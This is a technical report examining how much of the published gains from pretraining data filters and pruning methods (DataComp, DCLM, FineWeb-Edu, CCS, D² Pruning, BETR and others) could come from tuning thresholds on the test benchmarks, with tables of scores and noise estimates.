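The published data set, DataComp-1B, combines the 30% cut-off with a second filter that keeps pictures resembling ImageNet's training images. Training on it rather than on the unfiltered pool raises the score by 6.9 points on ImageNet and 4.2 points on the 38-task average. The ImageNet gain is the headline figure, although the filter was built with ImageNet's images. Gadre and colleagues tried six filters at this scale, which puts the previous section's ceiling on the gain from luck at 1.9 standard deviations, or roughly 0.8 to 1.3 points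 if the noise is again similar. Luck at this stage therefore accounts for less than half of the 4.2 points. Any fit to the 38 tasks is harder to quantify, because the team had already used those tasks to compare filters on the smaller pools.

### DataComp-LM's top 10%

The fastText cut-off in *DataComp-LM* is a better-supported choice, at least on CORE, the metric that Li and colleagues favoured. CORE rose by a little over one point each time the filter tightened. Without a measure of seed noise, the best available comparison is with two methods of extracting text from web pages that they call similar in performance. The resulting models differed by 0.4 points on CORE and 0.9 on the average of all 53 tasks. Those models were smaller, but by that standard the 10% filter's lead on CORE is probably more than noise.

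The gain from having a good filter is larger than the gain from tuning its threshold. At the scale of the sweep, the 10% filter scored 41.0 on CORE, and RefinedWeb, an existing data set built with rules but no quality classifier, scored 36.9. The two draw on different web text, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. In a smaller experiment with 1.4-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues compared results with and without the filter on the same text, and fastText raised CORE from 27.5 to 30.2. The best of six other kinds of filter reached 29.2.

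The choice of examples used to train the classifier affected CORE more than the filtering threshold did. Li and colleagues kept 10% of documents in each run and changed which documents served as good examples. CORE was 35.7 with Wikipedia, 34.7 with pages linked from Reddit, and 37.5 with a mixture like the one used for GPT-3. Across all the sets of examples tested, CORE varied by 6.3 points, compared with 2.3 points across the three thresholds. A curator with compute for only a few more runs would probably learn more from trying a different classifier than from testing more closely spaced thresholds.

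The winning threshold is also the strictest one tested, so the true optimum may be stricter still. More runs at 10%, 15% and 20% would not reveal that. Li and colleagues did use a stricter fastText threshold for the web text in the last stage of training their longest-trained model, but they also mixed in mathematics data. Because several things changed together, it is impossible to tell from the final scores whether the stricter threshold helped.

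### FineWeb's rules

Penedo and colleagues chose most of FineWeb's thresholds in two stages and used benchmarks only in the second. They started with two versions of one old web crawl, one of which an earlier experiment had shown to be worse training data. For more than 50 simple statistics, such as average line length, they compared the distributions in the two versions. Where the worse version had clearly more documents in some range, they set a candidate threshold at the edge of that range. For example, the worse version had far more documents in which the share of lines ending in punctuation was below 0.12, so 0.12 became a candidate threshold.

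This produced 16 candidates. Penedo and colleagues then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens for each, averaged the scores on eight benchmarks, and kept three filters:

| Filter | Candidate settings and average scores |
|---|---|
| Share of lines ending in punctuation | at least 0.12: **42.85**; at least 0.12, or exactly 0: 42.72; at least 0.08, or exactly 0: 42.59 |
| Share of characters in duplicated lines | one setting: **42.78** |
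| Share of lines shorter than 30 characters | at most 0.67: **42.65**; at most 0.69: 42.58; at most 0.5: 42.53 |

The settings in bold were kept. The paper gives the duplicated-line cut-off as 0.1 in its text and 0.01 in its results table, so anyone copying the filter should check the code. One of the rejected filters, based on lines with very few words, scored 42.61, 0.04 below the weakest filter that was kept.

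Differences this small are well within the noise. The shortened benchmarks have roughly 8,000 questions in all. By Wang's rule of thumb, a comparison of two models on them has a standard error of about 0.55 points. Averaging two models per data set might reduce that to 0.4, or about 0.3 for each score. The 16 scores have a standard deviation of about 0.24, so noise alone could account for the whole spread, and the ranking is weak evidence of which filters are best.

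The three filters may still be useful. Comparing distributions had already given a reason for each that did not depend on the benchmarks, and all 16 candidates may help by about the same amount. Penedo and colleagues also trained new models with the three filters combined, which removed 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by "about 1%". This is 1 point if they mean percentage points and 0.4 points if they mean a relative gain. Because the models were new, lucky training runs in the screening could not have inflated that figure, but the benchmark questions were the same. They later confirmed the gain from each stage of the pipeline with runs of 350 billion tokens.

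The FineWeb team noticed that C4, an older web data set, did better than theirs on HellaSwag, so they tested C4's filters one at a time. Dropping every line without closing punctuation gave the largest single gain on HellaSwag but removed about 30% of the tokens. The team left that filter out and used C4's others, which together removed about 7% and scored higher than the punctuation filter did alone. They used HellaSwag to help choose the filters, and it was also one of the eight benchmarks in the reported average.

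### FineWeb-Edu's score of 3

FineWeb-Edu is a much stricter selection from FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier on most of these ratings and used it to score all of FineWeb. They kept pages with a rounded score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

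FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3 for educational value. "The FineWeb Datasets" reports choosing this threshold by training models on versions of the data with different minimum scores. A minimum of 3 gave the best average on the benchmarks, and the paper describes it as the best compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning and other tests such as HellaSwag. The choice therefore involved a judgement about which tasks matter as well as the average score.

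In runs of 350 billion tokens, the educational filter raised MMLU from 33% to 37% and ARC from 46% to 57%. Madaan and colleagues measured seed noise of less than one point on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Even with a generous allowance for the truncated question sets, the 11-point gain on ARC is far larger than that noise, so picking the luckiest of a few cut-offs could not have produced it.

The FineWeb-Edu filter and the ARC benchmark reward similar material, so gains on ARC leave open how general the improvement is. Llama was instructed to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages, and ARC consists of grade-school science questions. Penedo and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better), on many kinds of writing. FineWeb-Edu improved perplexity from 12.2 to 10.2 on scientific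 papers and from 12.7 to 9.9 on Wikipedia's mathematics pages, but worsened it from 14.5 to 18.3 on general web text and from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit.

Li and colleagues provided a partly independent test of FineWeb-Edu by training their own models on it. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 140 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, scored 38.7 on CORE and 22.1 on all 53 tasks, compared with 36.9 and 19.8 for RefinedWeb. Some of these tasks, including HellaSwag and ARC, had also guided Penedo and colleagues, but most had not, so the lead over RefinedWeb is not confined to FineWeb-Edu's own benchmarks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the educational filter, because FineWeb and RefinedWeb differ in other ways too. Li and colleagues' own data set scored 44.1 and 25.0, on the tasks they had used to design it.

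### A record by 0.2 points

Small differences in score can also decide which filter counts as the state of the art. In *Devil in the Number*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) observed that numbers in a caption can distort its CLIP score. For example, a picture of a phone may score higher with a caption that gives the wrong model number than with one that gives the right number. They deleted numbers and bracketed text from the captions, recomputed the scores, and kept the highest-scoring image-caption pairs, using the original captions. They tested the filter on DataComp's smallest pool and reported beating the state of the art by 3.6% on "ImageNet distribution shifts", a group of six harder variants of ImageNet that includes sketches and unusual views.

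The 3.6% is a relative gain, from 5.5% to 5.7% accuracy. The table below also shows VTAB, a collection of varied visual tasks.

| Filter | ImageNet | ImageNet shifts | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, top 30% | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.0 |
| Numbers removed, top 30% | 4.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| CLIP score, top 40% | 4.4 | 5.0 | 17.3 |
| Numbers removed, top 40% | 4.6 | 5.1 | 17.1 |

At 30%, the new filter scores higher on the shifts but lower on the other two measures, by 0.3 and 0.2 points. Across both retention rates, it does better in three comparisons and worse in three. Xu and colleagues give no error bars or repeated runs, but their figures for the ordinary CLIP filter allow a rough check, because Gadre and colleagues had tested the same filter on the same pool. Gadre and colleagues report ImageNet scores of 5.0 for the top 40% and 4.5 for the top 50%, while Xu and colleagues report 4.4 and 4.2.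 The difference may be due to training noise or to images that had disappeared, since DataComp distributes links rather than the images themselves. Whatever the cause, the ordinary filter's score differed between the two papers by more than the new filter gained.

The record also depends on which competing filter is used for comparison. In Gadre and colleagues' full results for this pool, a plain filter that keeps the top 40% by the smaller version of CLIP also reaches 5.7 on the shifts. Another, which keeps the top 30% but discards the highest 2%, reaches 5.9. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of removing numbers from the captions, because the version of CLIP changed too. DataComp's filter uses one from OpenAI, while Xu and colleagues computed their new scores with one trained on LAION-2B.

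The underlying idea may still be right. The new filter led on ImageNet by about 0.2 points at both 40% and 50%, which is consistent with a small benefit at looser settings. Establishing a benefit of that size would take several seeds per filter, which takes little compute only at DataComp's smallest scale, where each run uses four GPU-hours.

### Keeping the judge out of the choice

Some projects have set aside part of their evaluation data before choosing a threshold. Gadre and colleagues kept three test sets secret, to be released after a year, so that entrants in their competition could not overfit to them. This does less to guard against overfitting in the organisers' own 30% threshold, which they chose and reported on the 38 public tasks.

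FineWeb2, a 2025 successor to FineWeb, covers more than a thousand languages. Its developers compared design choices on nine languages, then tested the finished pipeline on others they had not used in those comparisons. No single threshold can suit every language, because word lengths and punctuation habits differ, so the pipeline sets each language's thresholds from statistics of its own text. The test on new languages therefore checks the rule for setting thresholds, which users of the other languages will rely on. It is less able to show whether the pipeline was fitted to a particular type of benchmark, because tests in different languages often ask similar or translated questions.

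Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, took the separation further with FineWeb2's text. They trained a quality classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to filter French, so the classifier could not have learned anything peculiar to French text. A model trained on the filtered text had a higher average accuracy on French benchmarks than one trained with a filter built from French examples. But the Nordic group was the best of several language groups they tried, so its result may be partly luck.

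Their Chinese results also show a larger gain from filtering than from the choice of classifier. Average accuracy was 40.2% without a quality filter, 41.9% with a classifier trained only on Chinese, and 42.4% with one trained on many languages. For French, Turki and colleagues found that the multilingual classifier reached its full benefit only after they tuned the retention rate or trained it on harder negative examples. Tuning the rate on French benchmarks would undo the separation between choosing the filter and evaluating it, even if the classifier's training data came from other languages.

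The OLMo 2 report, from the Allen Institute for AI, divided its benchmarks into two groups. The developers used one group, which included MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, to guide their decisions about data and training. They kept AGIEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA for testing the finished models. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, so data that happened to suit MMLU's style of exam question would probably raise scores on both. GSM8K's school mathematics is a more demanding check because it is less like the benchmarks in the first group.

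Choosing a threshold on one test and judging it on another matters most when the filter is meant to remove knowledge. In Deep Ignorance, a 2025 study, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from a pretraining set and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. They tested the models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A low score is the goal here, so selection bias makes the score too low rather than too high. Suppose a curator tries several cut-offs, keeps the one whose model scores lowest on such questions, and cites that score as proof of removal. On average, the chosen model will have more hazardous knowledge than its score indicates, so it will seem safer than it is. The filter may also catch the topics in the questions but miss neighbouring ones.

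A curator can avoid this by setting the cut-off according to how well the filter sorts documents that experts have labeled, and using the questions only to test the finished model. It also helps to test whether the model can easily relearn what was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats and found substantial resistance to relearning. If the models' low scores had come only from a lucky training run, there would be no reason to expect this resistance.

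## How much of the gain in data-pruning papers could be tuning on the test set?

In the data-pruning (or *coreset selection*) study with the best published figures, luck from tuning on the test set probably explains at most about a sixth of the gain over random sampling at high pruning rates. Rival pruning methods often differ by only a few tenths of a point, and luck could entirely explain many of those differences.

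### How Coverage-centric Coreset Selection works

Older pruning methods give every training example a difficulty score and keep the hardest examples. The forgetting score, for instance, counts how often a model gets an example wrong after getting it right earlier in training. Keeping the hardest examples works well at low pruning rates but fails badly at high ones. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* reports that a model trained on the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 34.0% accuracy, while a random tenth gave 79.0%. Its explanation is that the hardest images tend to be unusual or mislabeled, so a small subset of only these leaves out the ordinary images.

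The paper's own method, CCS, can use any difficulty score and has three steps:

1. Remove the hardest share β of the data set.
2. Divide the range of the remaining scores into 50 bands of equal width.
3. Give each band an equal share of the budget and draw images from it at random. If a band has too few images, take them all and split the unused budget among the other bands.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. At a pruning rate of 90%, the CCS experiments set β to 30%, which removes the 15,000 hardest images. The method then draws 5,000 images from the remaining 35,000, initially aiming for 100 from each difficulty band. Some bands hold fewer than 100, so the crowded bands of easy images supply more than 100 each.

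The developers chose the cut-off β by trying values in steps of 0.1, separately for five data sets at five pruning rates, which makes 25 tuned cut-offs. They name no validation split for this search, and CIFAR-10 doesn't come with one, so they most likely compared the cut-offs by test accuracy.

### How much luck the search could add

The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy with the forgetting score. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

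| Pruning rate | Random | Hardest first | CCS without cut-off | CCS | Gain over random | Luck if all cut-offs were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.33 | 95.36 | 95.23 | 95.40 | 1.07 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 93.40 | 95.29 | 95.13 | 95.04 | 1.64 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 90.94 | 90.56 | 90.78 | 92.97 | 2.03 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 87.98 | 62.74 | 81.82 | 90.93 | 2.95 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 79.04 | 34.03 | 59.35 | 85.70 | 6.66 | 1.1 |

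The luck column applies the expected-maximum formula to the search for the cut-off β. β cannot exceed the pruning rate without leaving too few images, so steps of 0.1 allow at most four values at 30% pruning and ten at 90%. The run-to-run noise is the larger of the standard deviations reported for random sampling and for CCS, divided by √5 because each accuracy is an average over five training runs. The estimate also includes the question-sampling noise of a test set with 10,000 images.

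At pruning rates of 70% and above, luck accounts for about a sixth of the gain or less. The true share is probably smaller, because the cut-offs perform very differently and only those close to the best one have a realistic chance of winning by luck. At 90% pruning, selecting images without a cut-off gives 59.35, while a cut-off of 30% gives 85.70. Keeping only the easiest tenth of the images, which amounts to a cut-off of 90%, gives 80.62.

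A second experiment in the paper supports this. The developers chose subsets using ResNet-18, a small image classifier, then trained the larger ResNet-50 on them. At 90% pruning, CCS scored 85.65 and random sampling 78.94, the same 6.7-point gain as before. A lucky ResNet-18 run cannot raise a ResNet-50 model's score, but both experiments used the same test images, so the second would not reveal a cut-off that happened to suit them.

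The comparison with the hardest-first method at 30% pruning is much less secure. CCS leads by 0.04 points, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by more than that. The two CCS columns in the table should describe identical recipes at pruning rates of 30% and 50%, because the chosen cut-off is zero at both, yet their results differ by 0.17 and 0.09 points. With ResNet-50, the hardest-first method led at 30% pruning, by 95.22 to 95.08. The CCS paper claims only "comparable" accuracy at low pruning rates, which is fair.

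### A cut-off tuned without the test set

Unequal tuning can also distort a comparison even when chance hasn't inflated any score. At 90% pruning, CCS without its cut-off scores 20 points below random sampling, so its whole gain over random sampling depends on the cut-off, β. The older methods in the comparison have no such setting. Some of the advantage of CCS over them may therefore come from having a tuned cut-off rather than from its bands.

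*Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* includes a version of its method that ranks images by AUM, a score based on how strongly a model prefers an image's label to the next most likely one during training. This version removes a tuned share of the hardest images, then keeps the next hardest until the budget is filled, without using bands. On CIFAR-10 at 90% pruning, it reached 87.2% accuracy. In the CCS paper, keeping the hardest images by AUM gave 28.1%, while CCS with AUM gave 86.1%. Most of CCS's improvement therefore seems to come from removing the hardest images, although the two papers' training set-ups differ.

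This version chose its cut-off on a held-out tenth of the training pool. Most of the labels there were *pseudo-labels*, predictions from a model that was given true labels for only 10% of the pool. The predictions were 95.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 but only 49.2% accurate on SUN397, a dataset of scene images. Wrong labels can lead to a poor cut-off, but they cannot inflate the test score.

The gains over random sampling on CIFAR-10 are similar for the two papers at most pruning rates:

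| Pruning rate | CCS with AUM | AUM with a cut-off tuned on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 3.5 |

A method that avoided tuning on the test set gained slightly more than CCS at four of the five rates, which suggests that the gains of CCS did not come mainly from such tuning. The difference in gains at 90% comes from the baseline, since random sampling scored 79.0 in the CCS paper and 83.7 in the later one.

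*Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a third figure for a random tenth of CIFAR-10, 72.8. Liu and Han trained for 200 passes over the subset, while the CCS experiments used 40,000 training steps for every subset, whatever its size. The three random baselines differ by almost 11 points, ten times the estimated gain from luck in the CCS search. A curator therefore learns little from a gain over random sampling unless both models had the same training recipe.

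Even when a paper uses a validation split, anyone who quotes the better version of its method at each pruning rate is choosing by test accuracy. The pseudo-labeling paper, for example, reports two versions of its method. On a variant of CIFAR-100 in which some classes are much rarer than others, one scored 58.3 and the other 50.4 at 30% pruning, but the order reversed at 70%.

### When random sampling is one of the settings

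With a single band and no cut-off, CCS is random sampling. Its developers write that this "guarantees" that CCS, with suitable settings, will do at least as well as random sampling. The guarantee applies to the best possible setting, which a curator can only estimate.

If a sweep includes random sampling as one of its settings and the curator reports the highest test score, that score can't be lower than random sampling's, even if every other setting is slightly harmful. The chosen setting could still do worse than random sampling on new test images. The published CCS results did not have this advantage because the main experiments always used 50 bands, which excluded random sampling from the search.

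### Smaller leads from larger searches

*D² Pruning* (Maharana, Yadav and Bansal, 2023) tried to improve on CCS by considering which examples resemble one another. The method links each example to its *k* most similar neighbours and adds their difficulty to its own, giving more weight to closer neighbours. It then repeatedly picks the example with the highest total and lowers the totals of that example's neighbours, which discourages picking near-duplicates. Another setting controls how sharply those totals fall.

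For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they tried 44 combinations, from four values of *k* and eleven of the other setting. For ImageNet, they tried three combinations at each pruning rate and reported the best. They kept the rival methods at their published settings and don't mention a validation split for tuning on images. Their final settings for CIFAR-10 include *k* = 2, which is not among the four values they list, so they may have tried more than 44 combinations.

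The table shows the lead of D² Pruning over CCS in percentage points, using the figures that Maharana and colleagues give for both.

| Pruning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| 50% | −0.1 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| 70% | +0.3 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| 80% | +0.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| 90% | +0.2 | −0.4 | −1.7 |

When 44 settings are equally good, the best score among them is inflated by about 2.2 standard deviations on average. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.2 points per setting would be enough to produce every lead in the column. The CCS scores may also be partly luck, but they come from a smaller search.

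Based on the seed noise in the CCS paper and the size of the test set, luck could account for up to about 0.8 points on CIFAR-100, assuming five runs per setting. That would be at least half of each lead, but not all of it. The real figure is probably lower, because some of the 44 settings are clearly worse than others and similar settings select many of the same images.

The ImageNet leads are harder to explain by tuning on the test set. Picking the best of three settings adds at most 0.85 standard deviations. Liu and Han repeated several ImageNet recipes with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.13 points or less, and sampling error is also small with 50,000 test images. A lucky choice of setting should therefore add only about 0.2 points, compared with leads of 1.3 and 1.4 at two of the pruning rates. Differences between laboratories could still matter. Liu and Han note that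 the two papers used the same network and that Maharana and colleagues said they followed the CCS training settings, yet the papers' accuracies on the full data set were 73.5% and 73.1%.

Maharana and colleagues also tested their method as a web-data filter on DataComp's smallest pool. It averaged 17.0 over the 38 tasks, one point more than a plain CLIP filter that they retrained on the same images. DataComp originally reported 17.3 for that CLIP filter. They attribute their lower baseline to images that they could no longer download, which makes the comparison on the same images fairer. But 17.0 is the best result from three versions of their method, and the other two averaged 15.9 and 16.6. The one-point gain is thus about as large as the difference between versions, and smaller than the gap between the two baseline results.

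### Carrying a setting over to another data set

A curator can tune a setting on one data set and then test it on another without retuning. Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025) did this in *SubZeroCore*, with a method that needs no training before it selects images. The method extends *facility location*, which picks a subset so that every image closely resembles one of the chosen images. SubZeroCore also favours images from regions that are neither very crowded nor very sparse. Its only setting is a coverage target, which determines how many neighbours it uses to judge crowding.

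Moser and colleagues chose a target of 0.60 by comparing final test accuracies on CIFAR-10, then used it in their reported experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results therefore contain some selection bias. The choice of target mattered little at low pruning rates and a lot at high rates, where they claim the clearest advantage. But they used one target for all pruning rates, which left less room to fit the test set than choosing a separate one for each rate would have.

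ImageNet accuracy was not used to choose the target, so it serves as a held-out metric for that choice. At 90% pruning, SubZeroCore scored 54.0% on ImageNet, compared with 52.5% for plain facility location. At 80% pruning, the scores were 60.8% and 60.1%. The standard deviations between runs were below 0.2 points, so the improvement over facility location appears to be real. It is less clear whether SubZeroCore is the best method available, because the forgetting score did better at 90% pruning, with 55.3%, and the ImageNet comparison has no random baseline.

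The size of the subset can also be tuned. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, Chen, Su and Sun (2025) fine-tuned a language model to find the names of diseases, chemicals and genes in medical texts. They used a smaller model to score the difficulty of the examples that contain such names, then kept roughly the harder half of these, plus all the examples without names. Their model, BioSelectTune, beat a model trained on all the data on three of four test sets. Its largest lead was 1.5 points of F1, a score that penalizes both missed names and false alarms, and its average lead was 0.5.

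With a lead this small, it matters a great deal how a curator chooses to keep 50% of the data. Suppose the curator tries five equally good subset sizes and picks the one with the best average on the same four test sets. If the noise in that average is 0.4 points, luck alone will produce an average lead of about 0.5 points. The paper reports one score per model and no error bars, so the noise is unknown. The paper also tests BioSelectTune on two data sets that were not used for fine-tuning, which is a good check on the model as a whole. But that comparison leaves out the model trained on all the data, so it cannot show whether dropping half the examples helped.

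### When every method gets its best setting

One remedy for unequal tuning is to compare every method at its best tested setting. Liu and Han did this in a benchmark of eleven selection methods on four image data sets, with 1,674 training runs. They also counted the time each method needs to select its subset. Most methods must train a model or scan the whole data set before discarding anything. On CIFAR-10, this took at least 84 seconds for the methods they timed, while the fastest complete training run in the comparison took 63 seconds.

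Liu and Han set eight time budgets for CIFAR-10 and eight for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. At each budget, a method could use any tested combination of subset size and training length that it could afford. They took the combination with the highest mean test accuracy over three seeds and compared it with those of the other methods. Simple strategies won at all 16 budgets:

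| Strategy | Wins on CIFAR-10 | Wins on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset with equal numbers from each class | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated random sampling | 1 | 5 |
| All the data, for fewer passes | 5 | 3 |
| Nine methods that analyse the data before selecting | 0 | 0 |

*Repeated random sampling* draws a new random subset for each pass of training. Each pass is as short as one over a fixed subset, but the model sees far more of the data over many passes. If the draws use every image once before repeating any, this amounts to training on the full data set for fewer passes.

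Letting each method use its best tested setting is a form of tuning on the test set, and it inflates the accuracy of every method, including the winners. But the nine more elaborate methods, taken together, probably had more chances of a lucky score than the few simple strategies, at least at the budgets where they were feasible to run. They still trailed the winner by between 0.2 and 7.1 points. The bias makes the winning accuracies less trustworthy but strengthens the finding that elaborate selection was not worthwhile.

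Repeated random sampling's win at every budget is less certain than the general pattern. At three of the Tiny ImageNet budgets, it beat full-data training by 0.01 points, too small a difference to show which is better. When Liu and Han resampled their three seeds in all 27 possible ways, one of the elaborate methods won 12 of the 216 resulting comparisons on CIFAR-10 and none of the 216 on Tiny ImageNet. When they varied the estimated costs at random by up to 10%, an elaborate method won at one or more CIFAR-10 budgets in about a sixth of the trials.

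For comparisons at a fixed subset size, Liu and Han use peak test accuracy, the highest score at any point in training. They acknowledge that this means choosing the stopping point on the test set. They measured the effect in their budget experiments, where the peak exceeded the final accuracy by an average of 0.10 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on Tiny ImageNet.

The 16 budget results use final accuracy wherever it was available. Where it was missing, Liu and Han kept the peak score for elaborate methods but excluded the simple strategies, which again favours the elaborate methods, the losing side. Using peak scores throughout would change the winner at two budgets from repeated random sampling to full-data training.

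The benchmark doesn't answer the question for CCS or D² Pruning, because it includes neither. It also kept each method's own selection settings fixed and used one learning rate per data set. These settings can affect accuracy more than luck does. In one short run on a random half of CIFAR-10, halving the learning rate raised accuracy from 81.8% to 87.8%. With a tenth of CIFAR-10, EL2N, a difficulty score based on a model's errors early in training, reached 28.8% accuracy when Liu and Han computed it after one pass and 46.4% after twenty. Random sampling still did much better, at 72.8%.

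Faulty baselines can have an equally large effect. Liu and Han found a sign error in DeepCore, a widely used code library for data pruning. The error affected Herding, a method that picks examples whose average is close to the average of the whole class. Correcting it raised Herding's accuracy with a tenth of CIFAR-10 from 66.4% to 72.2%. Moser and colleagues also used DeepCore, and Herding came last in their ImageNet comparison at 90% pruning, but it came first at that rate in Liu and Han's corrected runs. The error may have affected the earlier result, though the two studies also trained their models differently.

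Some gains from selection are real but take more time to achieve. Training on a tenth of Tiny ImageNet chosen by Herding gave accuracy 3.9 points higher than training on a random tenth, but took 2.65 times as long, including selection. Liu and Han estimate that random sampling would match that accuracy with 14% of the images, and that the time Herding spends on selection would be enough to train on 30%.

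## How much of a tuned filter's gain survives on new tasks and larger models?

On other tasks, a filter tuned to a benchmark may keep all of its lead over unfiltered data or none of it, and the studies below include both outcomes. A lead over a rival filter is less likely to survive. With larger models and longer training the lead also narrows, often for reasons unrelated to luck. Each way of retesting a filter deals with a different part of the reported gain:

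| Retest | Luck in the training runs | Luck in the questions | Task-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same benchmark | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
| New questions of the same kind, same models | Keeps | Removes | Keeps |
| New tasks, same models | Keeps in part | Removes | Exposes |
| Larger model, same benchmark | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |

Testing a model on new tasks removes some of the luck of its training run, because a run can turn out well on one benchmark and not on others. Removing the rest requires retraining, since the new tasks still test the same model. The baseline needs the same retest as the filter, or its own good or bad luck will remain in the comparison.

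The last row is easy to misread because a second win on a much larger model rules out a lucky small run, but not a filter that helps only on the tasks used to tune it. Model size also changes the true scores, so a lead that disappears on a larger model may have been real on the small one.

### A filter built from the benchmark

Most curators fit their filters to benchmarks indirectly, by trying a setting and looking at the score. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) did it explicitly in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), uses an embedding model to turn the benchmarks' training questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into vectors, so that similar texts lie close together. They rank the documents by similarity to each question, and a document's score is its best rank for any question. They then train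 a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample, score the whole pool with it, and keep the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

They judged the results on ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and both versions of ARC. They call this set Core, but it is not the 22-task CORE of *DataComp-LM*. One version of their filter targeted those ten benchmarks and another targeted 39 other benchmarks, so the ten are held out only for the second version.

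For each data set, they trained 53 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and fitted curves of accuracy against compute. They express a filter's advantage as a *compute multiplier*. A multiplier of 2 means the model reaches the same accuracy with half the compute. The table gives multipliers relative to no filter on the ten benchmarks for two pools of web text. DCLM-Baseline is Li and colleagues' fastText filter.

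| Filter | RefinedWeb pool | Nemotron-CC pool |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 other benchmarks | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 4.7 | 4.7 |

When BETR targets the evaluation tasks, it needs 1.8 times less compute than DCLM-Baseline on one pool and 2.5 times less on the other, which the paper summarises as 2.1. When it targets other tasks, those figures drop to about 1.2 and 1.6. On a log scale, which is the fair way to compare multipliers because they compound, BETR then keeps a little over 70% of its gain over no filter, but only 30% to 50% of its lead over DCLM-Baseline.

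The ten benchmarks influenced both sides of that last comparison. Li and colleagues developed DCLM-Baseline with several of them in view, and Mizrahi and colleagues chose BETR's design by its scores on all ten. For example, scoring each document by its best match to any benchmark question gave 62.2, while scoring it by its average match gave 58.2. Scores from ten repeated runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of only 0.24, so chance doesn't explain that gap, but the design may still suit those ten benchmarks better than others.

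The average also hides losses on individual benchmarks. With the RefinedWeb pool, the version aimed at the 39 had multipliers of 0.7 on HellaSwag and 0.5 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense. Both are below 1, so a model needs more compute with that filter than without one to reach the same score.

Mizrahi and colleagues ran the test in the other direction as well. They trained models of 6.7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and measured them on both sets of benchmarks:

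| Filter | RefinedWeb: the ten | RefinedWeb: the 39 | Nemotron-CC: the ten | Nemotron-CC: the 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

On RefinedWeb, the filter aimed at the ten tasks gained 3.2 points on them but nothing on average across the other 39, where gains and losses cancelled out. Language understanding rose from 44.2 to 47.7 and world knowledge from 34.7 to 35.8, while symbolic problem solving, which includes logic and mathematics questions, fell from 22.5 to 20.8.

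On Nemotron-CC, the same method gained 3.5 points on the 39 benchmarks, so how well a filter generalises depends on the pool as well as the target. Nemotron-CC includes 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model rewrote, some of them as questions and answers, and selecting more of that text may help with many kinds of test. DCLM-Baseline gained more, 5.4 points, but the 39 benchmarks come from the suite that Li and colleagues used to evaluate their own data, so DCLM-Baseline may have an advantage on them. That may also explain why BETR beat it by only 0.1 and 0.2 points on these benchmarks, even when BETR targeted them directly.

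When Mizrahi and colleagues aimed the filter at the ten benchmarks' actual test questions instead of their training questions, the score rose from 62.3 to 62.4. Removing web text that overlapped with the test questions lowered the score by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. BETR's extra gain therefore comes from matching the kind of task rather than the specific questions, so testing on new questions of the same kind would not reveal how narrow the gain is.

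The gains are even narrower when a filter targets a single benchmark. Data chosen for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, raised accuracy on that test from 68.4 to 72.2 but lowered the ten-benchmark average from 56.0 to 54.6. Five of the ten single-benchmark filters improved on their target but left the average below that of unfiltered data, a loss that a curator checking only the target would have missed. Performance on the ten held-out benchmarks was flat between one and five targets, then improved as the number of targets rose to 39.

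### More tests outside the target

*Filter Like You Test* (Shechter and Carmon, 2025) builds an image filter that learns directly from ImageNet's training set. A scoring model assigns a weight to each image-text pair in a batch, and a CLIP model takes one training step on the weighted batch. The updated CLIP model then classifies a batch of ImageNet training images. Gradients from its errors pass back through the training step to the scoring model, which learns to give more weight to pairs that reduce those errors.

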